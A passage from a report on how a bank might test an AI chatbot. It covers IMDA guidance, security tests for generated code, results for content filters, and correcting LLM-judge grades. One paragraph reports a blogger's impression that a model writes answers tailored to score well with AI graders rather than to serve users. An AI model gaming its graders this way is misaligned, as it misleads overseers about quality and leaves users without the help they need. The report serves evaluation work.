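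IMDA also suggests that developers of question-answering applications may put correctness ahead of completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. This is poor advice when the omitted detail is an exception, because a customer who reads that transfers are free has no reason to ask whether transfers over £1,000 carry a fee.

If the bank also uses a model to write code, it needs two sets of tests. A functional test logs in as one customer and checks that the page displays that customer's balance. A security test logs in as the same customer and requests somebody else's balance, which the program should refuse. The requests to the model should include naive prompts. The bank can use types of weakness from the CWE catalogue as its classes, with enough tasks in each class to calculate a separate rate for it.

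Testers also need to check the tests themselves. LSCBench includes a task only if the vulnerable code failed its security tests and the repaired version passed them. For summaries, testers can delete the rule on large transfers from a complete summary and see whether their checker detects the omission. They should check the expected answers too, since *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites evidence that systematic errors in the answers to large benchmarks can change how models rank.

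### Filters and publicly reported incidents

If a ready-made filter could reliably block bad answers, a bank could skip much of this testing. Le Jeune and colleagues tried ten filters on 68 conversations from the incidents they had reviewed. To see how often the filters raised false alarms, they also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaved properly. For comparison, they had three general-purpose models do the same job using a list of hazards. The table shows six of the ten filters and all three models.

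| Filter or model | Harmful conversations flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 of 68 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 of 68 (56%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| LangChain Eval | 47 of 68 (69%) | 8 of 68 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 of 68 (75%) | 2 of 68 (3%) |
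| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 of 68 (90%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

LLM Guard flagged about half of the harmless conversations, so a company could hardly use it without adjustment. The paper reports a false positive rate of 40%, but that is the share of LLM Guard's alarms that were false (35 of 87).

The general-purpose models did much better, though GPT-4o had an advantage because the researchers had used it to draft the corrected versions. Even its 7% false alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, GPT-4o would flag about 90 of every 100,000 conversations correctly and about 7,300 wrongly. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the corrected versions kept the users' provocative messages and most customers don't write such messages.

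Such filters are a poor defence against wrong answers, the most common hazard in the incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that a filter can't recognise a false statement without a reliable source to compare it with. Air Canada's chatbot wrote a polite paragraph about refunds, and only someone who knew the airline's policy could have seen that it was wrong.

The incidents also provide little evidence about omissions, because the researchers included only publicly reported failures and users rarely notice an omission. The researchers warn against treating the 68 cases as a quantitative benchmark. They also work for Giskard, a company that tests AI products. The results are from early 2025, so newer filters may do better.

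### What the Starter Kit covers

IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part and on comments from more than 60. Its guidance covers five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decisions about people or organisations
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crimes
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the application's safeguards

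The table compares this list with the failures in the earlier cases.

| Failure | Tests in the Starter Kit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Accuracy, and support from the source | Developers have to write questions for their own subject |
| Omission | Completeness of answers and summaries | Someone has to decide which facts matter |
| Refusal of a legitimate question | Helpfulness, under undesirable content and data leaks | The section on off-topic questions concentrates on making sure the application refuses |
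| Insecure code | No risk or section heading of its own | Developers need separate security tests for generated programs |

IMDA treats omission as a form of inaccuracy, as when a medical chatbot leaves key information out of a patient's history. But one of its case studies shows how easily testers can neglect omission. The testing company Resaro used 400 samples to test a tool that summarises alerts about possible money laundering, comparing the facts in the summaries with the correct ones. The case study gives precision as the measure and does not mention recall, so a summary that left out the most suspicious payment could still score 100%.

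IMDA's guide doesn't cover insecure code because IMDA had other kinds of application in mind. The guide's examples are question-answering systems, summarisers and tools that write text such as marketing copy, and IMDA has left coding agents and other agents for later versions. A company could follow the whole guide without ever testing the security of the code its AI writes.

IMDA says its guidance aligns with the AI Risk Management Framework, especially the part on measurement, and the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IMDA recommends the framework to developers deciding which risks to test, while its own guide concentrates on how to run the tests. A bank could use both, but alignment with a general framework does not supply the missing security tests.

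### Grading by models and by experts

The bank's 1,200 questions, asked five times each, would produce 6,000 answers. If an expert took five minutes over each answer, grading them all would take 500 hours. An LLM judge could grade them far faster, but IMDA warns that such judges may grade the same answer differently on different runs, give longer answers higher grades and share the weaknesses of the model they are grading. It recommends that human experts check a sample.

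That sample can also correct the judge's total. Let $q$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of bad answers that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a failure rate of

$$r = qs + (1-q)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{r-f}{s-f} .$$

Suppose 5% of answers are bad, and the judge flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. It then flags 8.75% of all answers, and fewer than half of those are bad. If experts have measured $s$ and $f$ on their sample, the formula gives the correct 5%.

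The correction fails when the judge can barely distinguish good from bad. The judge that flagged 4.7% of worked solutions with a missing step also flagged 2.0% of intact ones. Its reported rate would rise only from 2.0% to 4.7% as the share of solutions with a gap went from none to all, so a change of half a percentage point in that rate would shift the estimate of $q$ by about 19 points. The bank should therefore measure $s$ and $f$ separately for omissions and for wrong statements.

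Models can also learn to write answers that score well with graders. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is another reason to have people grade some of the answers.

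Experts are an imperfect standard too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of AI-run exams, cites a computing course in which 28 graders using the same marking guide hardly agreed, and were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already graded. In a British medical exam, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. Two experts should therefore grade part of the bank's sample independently, so that the bank knows how far its "correct" grades depend on who gave them.

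A sensible division of labour gives experts the work that doesn't grow with the number of answers. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programs in 546 sittings. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, or about $750 in total, while a human examiner would have needed about 146 hours. People still spent two to three hours reviewing the topics for each exercise, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system. At the bank, experts could similarly write the list of required facts once and grade a sample of each round of answers.

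### Monitoring after release

The examiner's results also show why testing should continue after launch. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 graded results, and 13 came from one recurring error. According to *Explain Your Code*, this error was then corrected for every affected student. If staff had handled each appeal separately, they might have fixed 13 grades without fixing the cause. The bank should likewise sort complaints by cause, then search its records for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

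Complaints will reveal fewer of the bank's errors, though. The students knew what their programs did and had a grade to dispute, while a customer who gets the wrong fee may not discover it for weeks. So the bank also needs to review a random sample of conversations, including refusals, and repeat some of the questions to see whether the answers change. It has to count every question asked, including those that didn't get a proper answer, as the dispute in New York showed.

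Monitoring can't replace planned tests of rare classes of request. At 250 questions a week, roughly the number MyCity received, a class that makes up 1% of requests would appear only two or three times a week. The bank would need almost six months to collect the 60 questions it could have written before launch, and customers would rely on any wrong answers in the meantime.

IMDA recommends testing again at regular intervals, after user feedback reveals a gap, and whenever the model, instructions or other parts of the application change significantly. For the bank, a new fee table would be another reason to retest. Every later round should include the questions that the chatbot once failed, because fixing one answer can break another. But developers may gradually adjust the chatbot to the questions they know. The bank can guard against this by keeping some questions from them, as *Humanity's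 First Exam* does with 432 of its 544 prompts.

### Classes that nobody listed

No list of classes can be complete. IMDA accepts that a fixed set of questions mainly covers the problems its writers expected, so it also recommends open-ended exploration by people with varied backgrounds who behave like ordinary users and not only like attackers. Google is trying something similar on a larger scale. Until 15 December 2026, it is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes.

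The objection is correct, but it is a weak excuse for the failures described so far. Testers did not need unusual imagination to ask a chatbot meant for landlords about housing vouchers, to check whether a medical note mentioned the patient's mental health, or to try SQL injection on a login page. Many of these classes of failure were already covered by a law, a professional standard or a public catalogue.

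A random sample of real requests gives some protection against the remaining classes because it doesn't depend on anyone's list. If 300 independent requests produce no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 1%, though a class that makes up less than 1% of requests could still fail every time. The bank could therefore spend most of its budget on the classes it knows and the rest on a random sample.

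Testers can use the same sample to estimate how incomplete the list is. Suppose they sort 300 real questions by kind and find that 15 kinds appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 15 in 300 future questions, or 5%, will be of kinds not yet seen. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument about birthdays that appear only once in a model's training text. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide the questions. It also assumes that customers keep asking the same sorts of questions, which may stop being true when the bank introduces a new account.
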